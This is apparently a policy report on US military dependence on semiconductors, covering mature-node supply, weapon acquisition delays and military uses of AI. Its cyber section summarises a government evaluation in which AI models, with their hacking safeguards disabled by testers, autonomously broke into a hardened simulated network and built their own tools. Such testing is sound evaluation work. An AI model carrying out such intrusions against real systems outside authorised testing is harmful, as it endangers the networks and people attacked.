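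Russian weapons provide more direct evidence, because researchers have taken them apart. For *Silicon Lifeline*, a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Byrne, Somerville and colleagues examined 27 Russian systems used in Ukraine, including cruise missiles, communications equipment and electronic warfare systems. The systems contained at least 450 types of foreign-made electronic component, according to RUSI's *Russian weapons used against Ukraine contain western electronics* (2022). US-based companies had made about two-thirds of the components. Two of those companies, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, made nearly a quarter of all the Western parts, according to HeraldLIVE's *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts* (2022).

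These counts cover components and their makers, not nodes. Still, both companies mainly produce analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as the voltage from a sensor, and analog producers can use old manufacturing technology for much longer than makers of processors. RUSI's *Silicon Lifeline* (2022) quotes its co-author Gary Somerville as saying that precision-guided munitions have "very sophisticated processing units" and that Russia seemed unable to reproduce many critical chips at the same level and in quantity. "Sophisticated" here means beyond what Russian industry can make, which is a much lower standard than leading-edge.

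Russia had therefore built modern cruise missiles without a leading-edge fab, using chips it could buy but not make. That dependence supports the worry about supply, but it gives sellers only limited leverage, because ordinary chips are sold in huge numbers through many distributors and are hard to keep from a determined buyer. Reuters, which investigated the trade alongside RUSI, reported that Western technology was still reaching Russia after the invasion.

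### Why old chips stay in use

Part of the reason is physical. The Department of Defense's *Needs And Requirements for Microelectronics From the Acquisition Community*, a set of briefing slides, gives 0 to 70°C as the typical operating range of a commercial chip. Military equipment often has to work from −55 to 125°C. Satellites and nuclear weapons must also survive radiation, which can flip a stored bit or permanently damage the chip. Smaller transistors use less charge to store a bit, so a smaller disturbance can flip it. Engineers can compensate for this on newer nodes, but they have to test each new process and often change the circuit.

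They also need evidence that a chip will keep working, because a failed part in a flight-control system can kill the crew. Old chips have years of failure records. Commercial manufacturers' reliability data are often incomplete, according to the same slides. Replacing a certified chip with a faster one also means paying for new tests and possibly new software. Weapons take 10 to 15 years to field and then serve for another 15 to 30, so the Pentagon keeps buying the chips that designers chose at the start.

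Small orders make newer nodes harder to use. Fabs move wafers in batches of 25, and Radack and colleagues calculate that one batch of 300 millimetre wafers yields about 100,000 chips measuring 4 by 4 millimetres. That is far more than most military programmes need, but the fabs they describe process 30,000 to 60,000 wafers or more a month, so one batch is less than a thousandth of their output. For each small order, a fab has to reset some machines, and its engineers must help the customer adapt the design when they could be working on a phone chip that will sell in the tens of millions.

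Design costs are an even bigger obstacle. Suppose a custom chip costs $100 million to design. A company that sells 50 million phones pays $2 per phone, while a missile programme that needs 5,000 chips pays $20,000 per chip, before manufacturing costs. The National Academies note that rising design and mask costs have pushed some low-volume commercial products back to older nodes too. Customers can share the cost of masks by putting several designs on one wafer, but each must still pay for its own design.

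The Pentagon's terminology reflects its use of older chips. *Defense Perspectives Keynote* (Shenoy, 2022), a presentation by the department's chief microelectronics official, defined "state of the art" for one prototyping programme as 22 nanometres or smaller. Intel had brought 22 nanometre chips to market a decade earlier. The department planned two production runs a year for its own designs at those nodes.

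### Old chips have a supply problem of their own

The urgent risks to producing today's weapons are mostly at mature nodes. Respondents to the Bureau of Industry and Security survey said the shortage of 2020 to 2022 was particularly bad for 200 millimetre wafers and for nodes above 90 nanometres. Those nodes supply about 70 percent of US defence chips by value.

The factories are also wearing out. Among companies that run fabs, 65 percent reported problems with ageing equipment or buildings. One company told the bureau that its American plant was decades old and had more than 20 obsolete machines with no spare parts. Another said the cost of new equipment outweighed the return on defence orders. When a chip goes out of production, a commercial customer can usually redesign its product, but the Pentagon may be the last buyer and have thousands of weapons that need the part.

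Counterfeits can also get in when the original maker stops production and a contractor turns to a broker, who may sell used chips with new labels or chips that failed the factory's tests. A fake can pass a quick inspection and then fail in the heat or cold. Deliberate tampering is another worry, though it would take much more skill than fraud. The Pentagon has trouble spotting either because it often doesn't know who supplies its direct suppliers. In a 2022 review quoted by Shenoy, the department blamed manufacturers who "simply seek the lowest cost producers" and don't mind where the parts come from.

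More and more of those producers are Chinese. China already has about a third of older-chip capacity, according to Bloomberg, and more than half of the 56 very large fabs built worldwide since 1990 are there. The bureau estimates that the Chinese government gave its chip industry $150 billion in subsidies over a decade. *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, reports more than $40 billion from state funds for legacy chips alone since 2014.

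Subsidised Chinese fabs could gradually push competitors to close old lines or decline to replace them by selling chips for less than it costs those competitors to make them. In a war, China could then stop exports to weapons makers that no longer had another supplier. The memo, which argues for government action, reports that Taiwanese producers left some parts of the market after a price war in late 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that a flood of Chinese chips could defeat efforts to secure supply through domestic production, even with CHIPS Act subsidies. This is still a forecast. Cheap Chinese chips have not yet stopped an American weapons line, and many other countries still make chips at these nodes.

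A leading-edge fab would do little about any of this. It can't cheaply make a 130 nanometre analog chip, and using a $20 billion factory for that would waste most of the investment. Mature-node capacity costs much less. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security report, Texas Instruments expected to pay a little over $7 billion per fab in Texas, and the foundry SkyWater planned one in Indiana for nearly $2 billion. GlobalFoundries was spending $1 billion to raise output at its New York plant by 40 percent. A government that mainly feared running out of missiles would get more for its money from plants like these, or from a stockpile of the old chips it knows it will need.

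### Does spending understate the value of advanced chips?

Supporters of leading-edge fabs can fairly object that the 11 percent could matter more than the other 89 percent, because a chip's price is a poor measure of its importance. A radar may contain hundreds of old chips and one modern processor, and that processor may determine how many targets the radar can track or how well it picks out a small drone from background noise.

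It could, but the same radar would also stop working without a voltage regulator that costs a few dollars. Measuring by revenue tends to favour newer chips, because they cost more. If the survey had counted chips instead of dollars, the share under 28 nanometres would probably have been lower. We can't judge a chip's importance from its share of spending, but that doesn't mean the important processor has to be leading-edge.

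Radar also shows that a chip can be advanced without having the smallest transistors. American Affairs notes that the Pentagon does need the best signal-processing and analog chips, and that specialised American producers usually supply them. A radar's range depends partly on the chips that generate and amplify its radio signal. Shenoy's plans for the next generation of these chips relied on gallium nitride, which can handle more power than silicon, with features of roughly 40 to 150 nanometres. A leading-edge logic fab doesn't make such chips, but it might still improve the radar by making a better processor for the returning signals.

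### Which weapons gain from computing per watt?

The energy argument for newer nodes is stronger because it rests on a physical limit. A small drone can't make up for older chips by adding more of them, as a data centre can, because the extra chips would need more battery power, and every extra battery adds weight.

How much a more efficient chip helps depends on the weapon. Suppose a drone uses 200 watts to stay in the air and 20 watts for its computer. A chip that does the same work with 10 watts would extend the flight by only about 5 percent. It would be better to keep using 20 watts and do twice as much computing, which helps a lot if the drone must recognise targets by itself and very little if a human pilot is steering it. A ship or a ground radar has generators and cooling equipment, so its designers can more easily make do with an older processor.

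Most weapons use chips many generations behind the newest, and moving from 90 nanometres to 7 would save far more energy than moving from 3 to 2. An older CSIS article, *Semiconductors and National Defense*, argued that the most advanced AI systems needed chips of the 7 to 5 nanometre class. TSMC now makes 5 nanometre class chips in Arizona. Energy use is therefore a good reason for the Pentagon to want much newer chips in small drones and munitions, but in most cases a node one or two generations behind the newest would provide most of the benefit.

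### Are today's purchases a guide to future needs?

The Pentagon's current chip purchases are a poor guide to whether weapons need leading-edge chips. They reflect decisions that designers made 10 or more years ago and security rules that have kept the Pentagon from buying most foreign-made leading-edge chips. We would expect these chips to be a low share of purchases if weapons didn't need them, but also if weapons did need them and the Pentagon couldn't get them.

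There are some signs of change. In 2023 Boeing and Northrop Grumman joined a Pentagon programme to make test chips on Intel's 18A process, according to the National Academies. Companies in the Bureau of Industry and Security survey expected US defence chip sales to grow from $13 billion in 2022 to $35 billion in 2027 and $49 billion in 2032, the fastest growth of any use they were asked about. But making test chips doesn't mean the companies use 18A in weapons, and the sales forecast doesn't separate old nodes from new ones. The forecast also came from sellers, who attached many caveats, and the bureau didn't ask the buyers.

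American Affairs concedes that few of the most advanced chips are in fielded weapons and bases its case on what AI will require. That is reasonable, but the evidence for it has to come from AI, not from the F-35. Even conventional weapons would make a new fab valuable in one way. If engineers design a missile around a 3 nanometre chip today, and it takes as long to field and serves as long as its predecessors, the Pentagon will still need that chip in the 2050s. By then, 3 nanometres will be a mature node with supply problems of its own.

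## How long does a new chip take to reach the armed forces?

A new chip usually takes more than a decade to reach American troops if it goes into a major new weapon, but it can arrive in two or three years inside a small drone. AI software that runs in a data centre can arrive within months. Most of the delay comes from designing, testing and buying the weapon, not from making the chip, so a new fab does little to shorten the wait.

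### From requirement to first use

The Pentagon buys a major weapon in stages, with formal decisions called milestones between them:

1. Requirement. A service sets out what it needs, such as a radar that can track a certain number of missiles, and compares ways of getting it.
2. Technology maturation, from Milestone A. Contractors build and test the riskiest parts.
3. Development, from Milestone B. The Pentagon commits to the programme, and a contractor designs the whole weapon.
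4. Production, from Milestone C. The contractor builds small numbers at first, while military testers try the weapon in realistic conditions.
5. Initial operational capability. Some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it, though most may still be waiting.

Engineers settle most of the electronics in the first few years after Milestone B, although no milestone sets a date for choosing the chips. They need to pick the main processor early because the circuit boards, power supply, cooling and software depend on it. Changing it becomes expensive after about the critical design review, where engineers show that the design is complete enough to build. A new processor then requires new boards, reworked software and repeated tests.

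In practice the choice of processor narrows sooner. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, criticises the Pentagon for fixing cost, schedule and performance targets before design work starts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) warns that programmes then spend years building to old requirements and may deliver weapons that are already obsolete. Fixed targets also give contractors a reason to choose a processor with a long record, since a newer one could disrupt the schedule.

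One remedy is a modular design, whose standard connections let a later team replace a processor card with a better one. Most programmes that GAO surveyed use this approach or plan to. It helps only if the aircraft or vehicle can power and cool the new card.

### What the 12-year average counts

GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes, which are expected to cost more than $2.4 trillion in total. GAO found that the average time to deliver a capability has risen to over 12 years for the 75 "major defense acquisition programs" among them. That average excludes the other 29 programmes, of which 23 are on a faster route and six have not formally started.

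For each major programme, GAO counts the months from programme start, usually Milestone B, to initial operational capability, using the planned date if the programme hasn't reached that point. The 43 programmes that have reached it took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 are expected to take an average of 149 months, or 12.4 years. For the remaining 15, the date is either unreported or classified. The average for the 60 programmes with dates is 137 months, or 11.4 years, so "over 12 years" seems to describe the 17 that haven't yet reached initial operational capability.

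The actual wait is probably longer than either figure. The count usually starts after the Pentagon has written the requirement and tested the riskiest technology. The average leaves out six programmes that are so far behind schedule that they don't have new dates yet. Eight others postponed tests or reviews in the past year without moving the final date, which GAO considers a sign that more delays are coming. Programmes that fail never get a delivery date. The Space Force cancelled OCX, a new control system for GPS satellites, in April 2026 after 13 years and more than $7 billion, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026).

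On the other hand, the list is full of submarines, warships, aircraft and satellites. Eleven to twelve years is a fair estimate for a major weapon, but simpler equipment, such as a radio, should take less time.

### The five-year route

Congress created a quicker route, the middle tier of acquisition, in 2015. Programmes that use it skip many of the usual reviews and should finish within five years. They can either build a working prototype or produce something already proven. The limit applies to each effort separately, so a programme can spend up to five years on a prototype and then up to five more producing it.

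The route suits technology that already works, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 brought immature technology. The Pentagon rates maturity from 1 to 9, and GAO generally counts anything below 7 as immature. At level 7, a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some programmes started at level 3 or 4, which is closer to a laboratory experiment. Eight of the 18 are still on the route, and seven of those still have immature technology.

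The Army's augmented-reality headset for soldiers is an extreme case. Three efforts in eight years have produced nearly 10,000 headsets that don't meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. Even programmes that finish on time may not deliver anything usable. In GAO's previous review, 15 programmes on the route planned to reach a first capability, but six of them expected to need several more years of development after their five-year effort ended (summarised in Carson, 2026, *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*).

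The F-15EX fighter did much better. It started with technologies at level 7 or above and reached full-rate production within five years. But it is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so much of the development work was already done.

A leading-edge chip could be mature or immature on this scale, depending on how the Pentagon uses it. A processor that runs in millions of laptops is proven as a commercial product, but nobody knows how it will behave in a missile until someone has tested it under the vibration, heat and cold it would face there.

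### The F-35's new processor

The F-35 fighter's upgrade, Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), has taken about as long as many new weapons do, even though putting a new processor into an existing aircraft ought to be faster than building a new aircraft. TR-3 replaces the core processor, memory and cockpit displays, and provides about 25 times the computing power, according to Airforce Technology's *Snapshot*. The Pentagon needs TR-3 for Block 4, a larger package of new weapons, better sensors and electronic warfare equipment.

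Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, picked a supplier for the jet's new processor in 2018. The $1.9 billion upgrade was due in April 2023, according to Defense One (2025). GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) traces the delay to the processor, a new set of sensors and the software. The processor's design was immature, so the supplier delivered too few units, late and with defects. Programme officials considered the design mature only in July 2025. By then the sensors were also late, and the software was unstable. Test pilots found that the software did not start up reliably and that the radar and cockpit displays had faults.

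DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, describes the TR-3 software as a "rehost" of the old version. The engineers' first task was mainly to make the new hardware do what the old hardware already did. Even so, the latest version was unsuitable for dedicated operational testing in fiscal 2025. Software for the older processor also had stability problems that year, so the new chip wasn't the only cause.

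The armed forces at first refused to accept aircraft without a working upgrade, so Lockheed parked the jets at its own sites. In July 2024 the Pentagon began accepting them for training only, holding back about $5 million per aircraft. It had accepted 174 by May 2025. Newer jets with TR-3 still could not fly in combat in June 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. Airforce Technology reports that full combat certification isn't expected until 2027. That would be nine years after Lockheed chose the supplier.

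Older F-35s then need the hardware as well. *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades* (Satam, 2026) reports that a US Navy depot finished its first conversions of existing F-35Bs only in mid-2026. Britain has TR-3 in 13 of its 47 aircraft. The programme has also cut back Block 4 and delayed it from 2026 to 2031 at the earliest, partly because some of the planned features need a better engine. More computing power is of limited use if the aircraft can't get rid of the heat, and Defense One reports that production of an improved cooling system won't start until 2033.

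The F-35 upgrade was probably slower than most, because Lockheed kept building aircraft at a high rate while still developing it. A simpler aircraft with fewer sensors might get a new processor much sooner. The F-35 remained useful despite the delay. Air Force officials praised its performance in recent Middle East operations, according to Military Times' *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say* (2026). Since TR-3 jets could not yet fly in combat, the aircraft that fought presumably had the older processor.

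### RAMP-C: opening the newest node to weapons designers

Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial (RAMP-C) started with the chip instead of the weapon. The Pentagon launched it in 2021 to give defence companies access to Intel's 18A process, which was still in development. Intel (2026) announced the programme's completion on 28 July 2026.

Intel first developed the process and the design kits. Next it brought in customers and added more ready-made circuit designs. In the last phase, which the Pentagon awarded in April 2024, defence companies sent prototype designs to the fab and tested the chips that came back. Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* lists Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm among the participants, along with Boeing, Northrop Grumman and two smaller defence suppliers. The programme paid for test chips for at least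 some of them. An Intel executive said the money let companies work with unfinished design kits, which they normally wouldn't do.

The defence prototypes took nearly five years, but for much of that time nobody could have made a finished product on 18A. Intel launched its first 18A laptop processors in January 2026, so the prototypes were only months behind the first commercial product. That is a big improvement on 2022, when the Pentagon was calling decade-old technology "state of the art".

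The prototypes still have to be built into weapons. Intel hasn't named a weapon that will use 18A or any customer it won through RAMP-C, though secrecy could explain why. The next step is the Secure Enclave programme, which is meant to produce such chips in quantity. RAMP-C has probably removed a few years from the start of the process by letting designers learn the node early, but it doesn't shorten the decade that follows Milestone B.

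### Drones, short-lived satellites and software

The armed forces can avoid much of that decade by buying equipment they don't expect to keep for long. In August 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had fielded only hundreds, but that was still far faster than a major programme.

The Space Development Agency does something similar with satellites. It buys them in batches and designs them to last about five years, so each new batch can use newer electronics. The first 42 communications satellites of its first operational batch were launched in September and October 2025, a year late, and the agency expects them to be in operational use in early 2027. GAO complains that the agency orders new batches before it has learned much from the previous ones, which may make the satellites worse but keeps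 their chips more up to date.

Software can reach the armed forces even faster. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. By February 2026 it had more than a million users. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for new commercial models to be available to the department within 30 days of their public release. These models run on chips in data centres, so installing them doesn't require modifying aircraft.

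User numbers don't measure whether GenAI.mil has made the armed forces better at fighting, and many people may use it for routine paperwork. Software isn't always quick to reach users, and OCX, which was mostly software, failed after 13 years. GenAI.mil offers people at desks a product that already existed, whereas OCX had to control a satellite network that armies, airlines and phone users depend on. AI that chooses targets or steers weapons will need testing more like OCX's than like a chatbot's.

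In November 2025 the Pentagon also announced a wider overhaul, the Acquisition Transformation Strategy. It calls for more modular designs, testing suited to the size of each programme, and managing related weapons as a group. The strategy raises the idea of a new route that would use commercial products to deliver a complete chain of sensors, communications and weapons within 24 months of a request.

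The visible results so far are mostly increases in quantity. American Machinist's *Lockheed, Pentagon in 10-Year Deal for F-35s* presents October's F-35 agreement as the latest example of the strategy, following deals to expand missile production. The Pentagon plans to buy at least 850 more F-35s, out of total production of 156 a year for a decade, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes biggest-ever F-35 deal*. Longer contracts may help suppliers deliver on time, but they don't bring new designs into service sooner. Earlier reforms had the same aim as the current ones and didn't achieve it. We can't use GAO's 12-year average to judge whether the current reforms work, because its schedule data mostly date from September 2025, before the overhaul.

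### A decision in January 2027

This example assumes that the Pentagon decides in January 2027 to buy something that uses the newest chips, and that engineers choose the chip that day. It also assumes that the newest chips are 2 nanometre class, that the node entered mass production in January 2026, and that each acquisition route takes exactly as long as advertised. The software takes six months to approve and runs in an existing data centre with chips of the same age.

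| Route | Time to first use | First use | Age of node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major new weapon | 12 years | January 2039 | 13 years |
| Five-year route | 5 years | January 2032 | 6 years |
| Drone purchase | 2 years | January 2029 | 3 years |
| AI software | 6 months | July 2027 | 1.5 years |

Some of these assumptions understate how old the chip would be. If the five-year programme needs one effort for a prototype and another for production, first use could come as late as 2037, when the node would be 11 years old. A cheap drone would probably carry an older chip from the start. For the major weapon, the table slightly overstates the chip's age. If engineers waited until January 2030 and then chose a year-old node, it would be 10 years old in 2039. Software also has an advantage that the table doesn't show, because the owner of a data centre can replace its chips at any time.

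If new nodes keep arriving every two and a half to three years, the chips in a major weapon that takes thirteen years to enter service would be four or five nodes behind by then. If each node also improves efficiency as much as TSMC expects its next one to, the newest chips in 2039 would do three to six times as much computing per watt as the weapon's chips.

Slow acquisition can therefore cancel a lead in chipmaking. A rival whose best chips were always five years behind could still field a weapon with slightly better chips than the American one if it took six years instead of twelve. To have the weapon ready in January 2039, it would choose its own year-old node in January 2033, equivalent to the world's newest from January 2027. The example leaves out cost, quantity and every other part of the weapon, but it suggests that cutting a few years from acquisition could be worth as much to the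 armed forces as a few years' lead in chips.

### Why armed forces absorb new technology slowly

Bureaucracy only partly explains the delay. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, like electricity or the computer. They argue, mainly from the history of electricity, that such technologies change warfare broadly but late. Much of the effect comes indirectly, through higher productivity across the economy. The militaries that can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology benefit most.

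The economist Paul David described this kind of delay in factories. The first owners to buy electric motors often used one large motor to replace the steam engine and changed nothing else, so they gained little. The big improvement came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. An air force that adds an AI planning tool but keeps the same staff, meetings and approval rules may be making the same mistake.

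Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that how soon a military adopts an innovation depends on what it costs and how much the organisation must change to use it, so money alone may not be enough. The British navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies went further in building their fleets around it. By this reasoning, an AI assistant for paperwork should spread quickly because it is cheap and threatens few careers. A swarm of drones that replaces crewed aircraft may also be cheap, but it would require an air force run by pilots to become a different kind of organisation.

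Ding and Dafoe give governments a reason to value chipmaking even if few new chips reach weapons, because a strong AI industry could help the armed forces indirectly. But the industrial base they describe includes software, electricity and skilled people as well as fabs, so their theory doesn't favour spending on fabs over the rest. On Horowitz's account, a country could lead in chips and still lose its advantage to a rival that reorganises its armed forces faster.

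The history may also be a poor guide to AI. Electricity needed new wires, motors and buildings, whereas much AI can spread through computers and networks that armed forces already have. AI could also speed up some of the work that causes delays, such as finding the faults in TR-3's software. It would help less with flight tests, spare parts or generals' reluctance to give up commands.

### War shortens the wait, but not equally

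The war in Ukraine shows how quickly an army can change when it has to. In 2022, small drones mainly helped Ukrainian artillery find targets. By February 2025, tactical drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems, according to an estimate by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI. When jamming broke the radio links to attack drones, both sides began using models that trail a fibre-optic cable. Ukraine's forces could buy a batch of drones, try them at the front and ask for changes without waiting years for a formal requirement.

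Complex weapons took longer to field in the same war. The United States backed F-16 training for Ukrainian pilots in May 2023, but the first aircraft did not arrive until the summer of 2024, even though other air forces had flown the F-16 for more than 40 years. Pilots, mechanics, spare parts and airfields had to be ready first. The war sped up the fielding of drones more because they were cheap enough to lose and simple enough to change.

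American experience supports this. During this year's fighting in the Middle East, the Air Force certified new weapons for the F-35 much faster than the months or years it normally takes, according to Military Times. Officials gave no figures, and connecting a weapon to an existing aircraft is far easier than designing either one. But the example shows that some of the peacetime delay is a choice. Officials accept a long wait in peacetime to avoid accidents and wasted money, but waiting during a war leads to deaths.

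None of this shows that wartime speed depends on leading-edge chips. Ukraine's drone makers relied heavily on cheap commercial parts. They needed a large, steady supply of good enough chips and permission to keep changing the design.

### Delay cuts both ways

For the next ten years or so, these lead times weaken the case for a leading-edge fab as a source of chips for major weapons. A warship or fighter whose programme starts in 2027 will probably not enter service before the late 2030s, whatever fabs the United States has by then. If AI changes warfare sooner, it will mostly be through data centres, drones and upgrades to existing weapons.

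By the same arithmetic, some decisions about weapons for the late 2030s are urgent now. For a weapon due in January 2039, engineers will probably choose the processor by about 2030. They will want test chips a year or two before that, and design kits earlier still. A foundry that opens its newest manufacturing process to defence companies only in 2035 will be too late for that weapon. The choice of processor is hard to reverse, so if the only suitable process in 2030 is in Taiwan, the weapon could depend on Taiwan for decades.

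Missile programmes need few chips, however. Even if each processor covers 100 square millimetres, one batch of wafers holds about 15,000. At a 70 percent yield, about 10,000 would work, twice as many as a programme for 5,000 missiles needs. The Pentagon could order that batch soon after the design passes its tests and store the chips until the missiles are ready. It would still need a secure source for that batch, and for another if engineers later changed the design.

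## Which military uses of AI depend on leading-edge chips?

Most military uses of finished AI models depend far less on leading-edge chips, or chips close behind them, than training the best models does. Hacking, intelligence analysis, planning and much weapons research can run on AI chips several years old, if a military has enough of them. Older chips are harder to use in small drones, which have to carry their chips and the batteries that power them.

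| Use | Where the AI runs | Would older AI chips do? | Best model or many copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Data centre | Yes, once the model exists | Best model first, then copies |
| Intelligence analysis | Data centre | Yes, in large numbers | Many copies |
| Planning and targeting | Data centre or headquarters | Mostly | Best model for planning, copies for targeting |
| Weapons research | Data centre | Often | Best model |
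| Autonomous drones | Aboard the drone | For simple tasks | A small model in every drone |

"Older AI chips" here means roughly the 7 and 5 nanometre classes, not the 90 nanometre chips common in weapons. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is in the 7 nanometre class, and its H100 and H200 are in the 5 nanometre class. All three are behind the leading edge in 2026, though the United States still restricts their export to China.

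### Making a model and running it

Training needs the most computing in one place. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts leading American training runs at about 100,000 AI chips. At $30,000 per chip, that is $3 billion of hardware, though the owner can reuse it for later models. The chips all adjust the same model, so they have to keep exchanging results, and slow connections leave them idle.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that engineers can partly compensate for worse chips, although training becomes harder. Its R1 model rivalled OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, even though DeepSeek had to use Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. According to ICLE's policy brief *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15 percent, just to manage traffic between chips. The workaround also took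 up the time of very good engineers.

Inference takes far less computing per task than training, but the total can still be enormous if millions of people or programs use the model at once. Fine-tuning, in which a lab trains a finished model a little more on specialised examples, falls between the two. A lab can fine-tune some models with a single server of eight chips.

A country with more computing can have the best model, or it can run more copies of a model that its rival also has. ICLE quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks export controls work largely by limiting how much AI China can run. In the same brief, the chip analyst Dylan Patel argues that a trained model does almost nothing for an economy or an army until somebody has the computing to use it widely. CSIS, by contrast, considered national chip totals the wrong measure. It projected that the United States would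 have three times as many AI chips as China, but argued that China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to match the American models.

Each argument is right about some military uses. A weapons designer may need one excellent answer, and many mediocre ones may not be a substitute. An agency that reads intercepted messages needs an adequate answer about every message.

### Cyber operations

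The best recent evidence on hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier AISI tests, this one had no deliberate route in, and its security was much stronger.

Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details. The researchers' only instruction was to obtain the stored, scrambled password of the administrator of the company's research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own hacking tools.

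GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

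The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A router error let the models pretend to be inside the network, so they could skip the step of breaking into its outer computers.
- One important Windows protection for passwords was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
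- The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most real companies.

A military target would probably have defenders, and its most important systems might not be connected to the internet. Tests on real software and hardware also show more modest abilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges and none of the hardest, "elite" ones. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks on their own.

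The $168 cost of an attack works out at about $11 an hour. A Chinese university's contract to rent AI chips this year, described below, came to about $12 an hour if it covered one server with eight H200s running all the time. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's price includes a profit margin and OpenAI shares each group of chips among many customers. But it suggests that one attack needs roughly a server rather than a data centre.

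An attack therefore doesn't have to run on leading-edge chips. If an attacker's older chips needed four times as many hours of computing, and each hour cost the same, the median run would cost $672, which any government could easily afford. Older chips could also make the attack slower unless the attacker split the work among more of them, and speed matters more when a security team is trying to stop the attack.

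The model itself is harder to replace. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, and a thousand more might have failed too. AISI has found that AI agents can solve harder tasks when they are allowed to use more computing, but extra attempts help little until the model is good enough. Making a model that good takes the kind of cluster that only a few companies own.

An attacker can also wait for someone else to release a capable model. Some developers publish their models' "weights", the internal numbers produced by training, for anyone to download and run. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best such models in mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Britain's cyber agency expects downloadable models to match the Astra models at hacking during 2027.

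That forecast could be wrong. AISI measured the gap before downloadable models had time to match the big jumps that closed models made in April 2026, and it warned against assuming that they would. In a later test, Kimi K3, another downloadable model, also trailed the leading American models. If the gap stays at around half a year, the best chips give a country a short lead in cyber attacks.

A short lead in AI can still help defenders, who can use the best model to find and fix their own weaknesses before an attacker has a similar one. Defenders need more computing power than a single attacker because they have to check every system they own, while the attacker needs only one way in. How many copies of the model defenders can run therefore matters almost as much as how good the model is.

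### Intelligence analysis

Armed forces use AI to sort through more pictures, video and messages than people could look at. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, used AI to pick out objects in drone video. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* reports that one of Maven's first problems was that the Pentagon's existing computers were completely unsuited to modern AI.

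Maven had to get AI chips, but these were 2017 chips, and Nvidia's best that year was made on a 12 nanometre process. The Pentagon hadn't bought suitable computers, and a better fab would not have solved that problem.

Intelligence work today also includes reading and summarising text, and here the amount of computing depends on the amount of material. Suppose an agency collects 10 million messages a day and each takes 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That makes 10 billion tokens a day. AISI compared the price of 100 million tokens for several models in its cyber tests, and the same prices would give the following bills:

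| Model | Price per 100 million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $8,500 | $3.1 million |
| GLM-5.2 (downloadable) | $46 | $4,600 | $1.7 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (downloadable) | $1.19 | $119 | $43,000 |

Fresh messages would probably cost more than this, because an AI agent in a cyber test keeps rereading its own earlier work, and providers charge less for repeated text. Video would need far more computing than messages.

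The cheapest model costs about a seventieth as much as the most expensive, whereas three generations of better chips give less than three times as much computing per watt. Price is an imperfect measure of computing, and the cheapest model was clearly worse at long cyber attacks. But it might be good enough for a simple job, such as flagging messages that mention a particular ship. An intelligence agency could then gain more by choosing a smaller model than by getting newer chips.

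Chips still limit how much an agency can examine, and how closely. With ten times the computing power, an agency could look at every satellite image instead of one in ten, or have a better model check the first model's findings. The number of chips probably matters more here than in any other military use, but many of them can be older chips.

### Planning and targeting

Planning tools suggest courses of action, test them in war games and write orders. Targeting tools combine reports from radars, satellites and drones, then suggest what to attack and with which weapon. China's military wants both. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests covering command, cyber, intelligence and targeting that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The requests show what units wanted, but not whether they got working systems.

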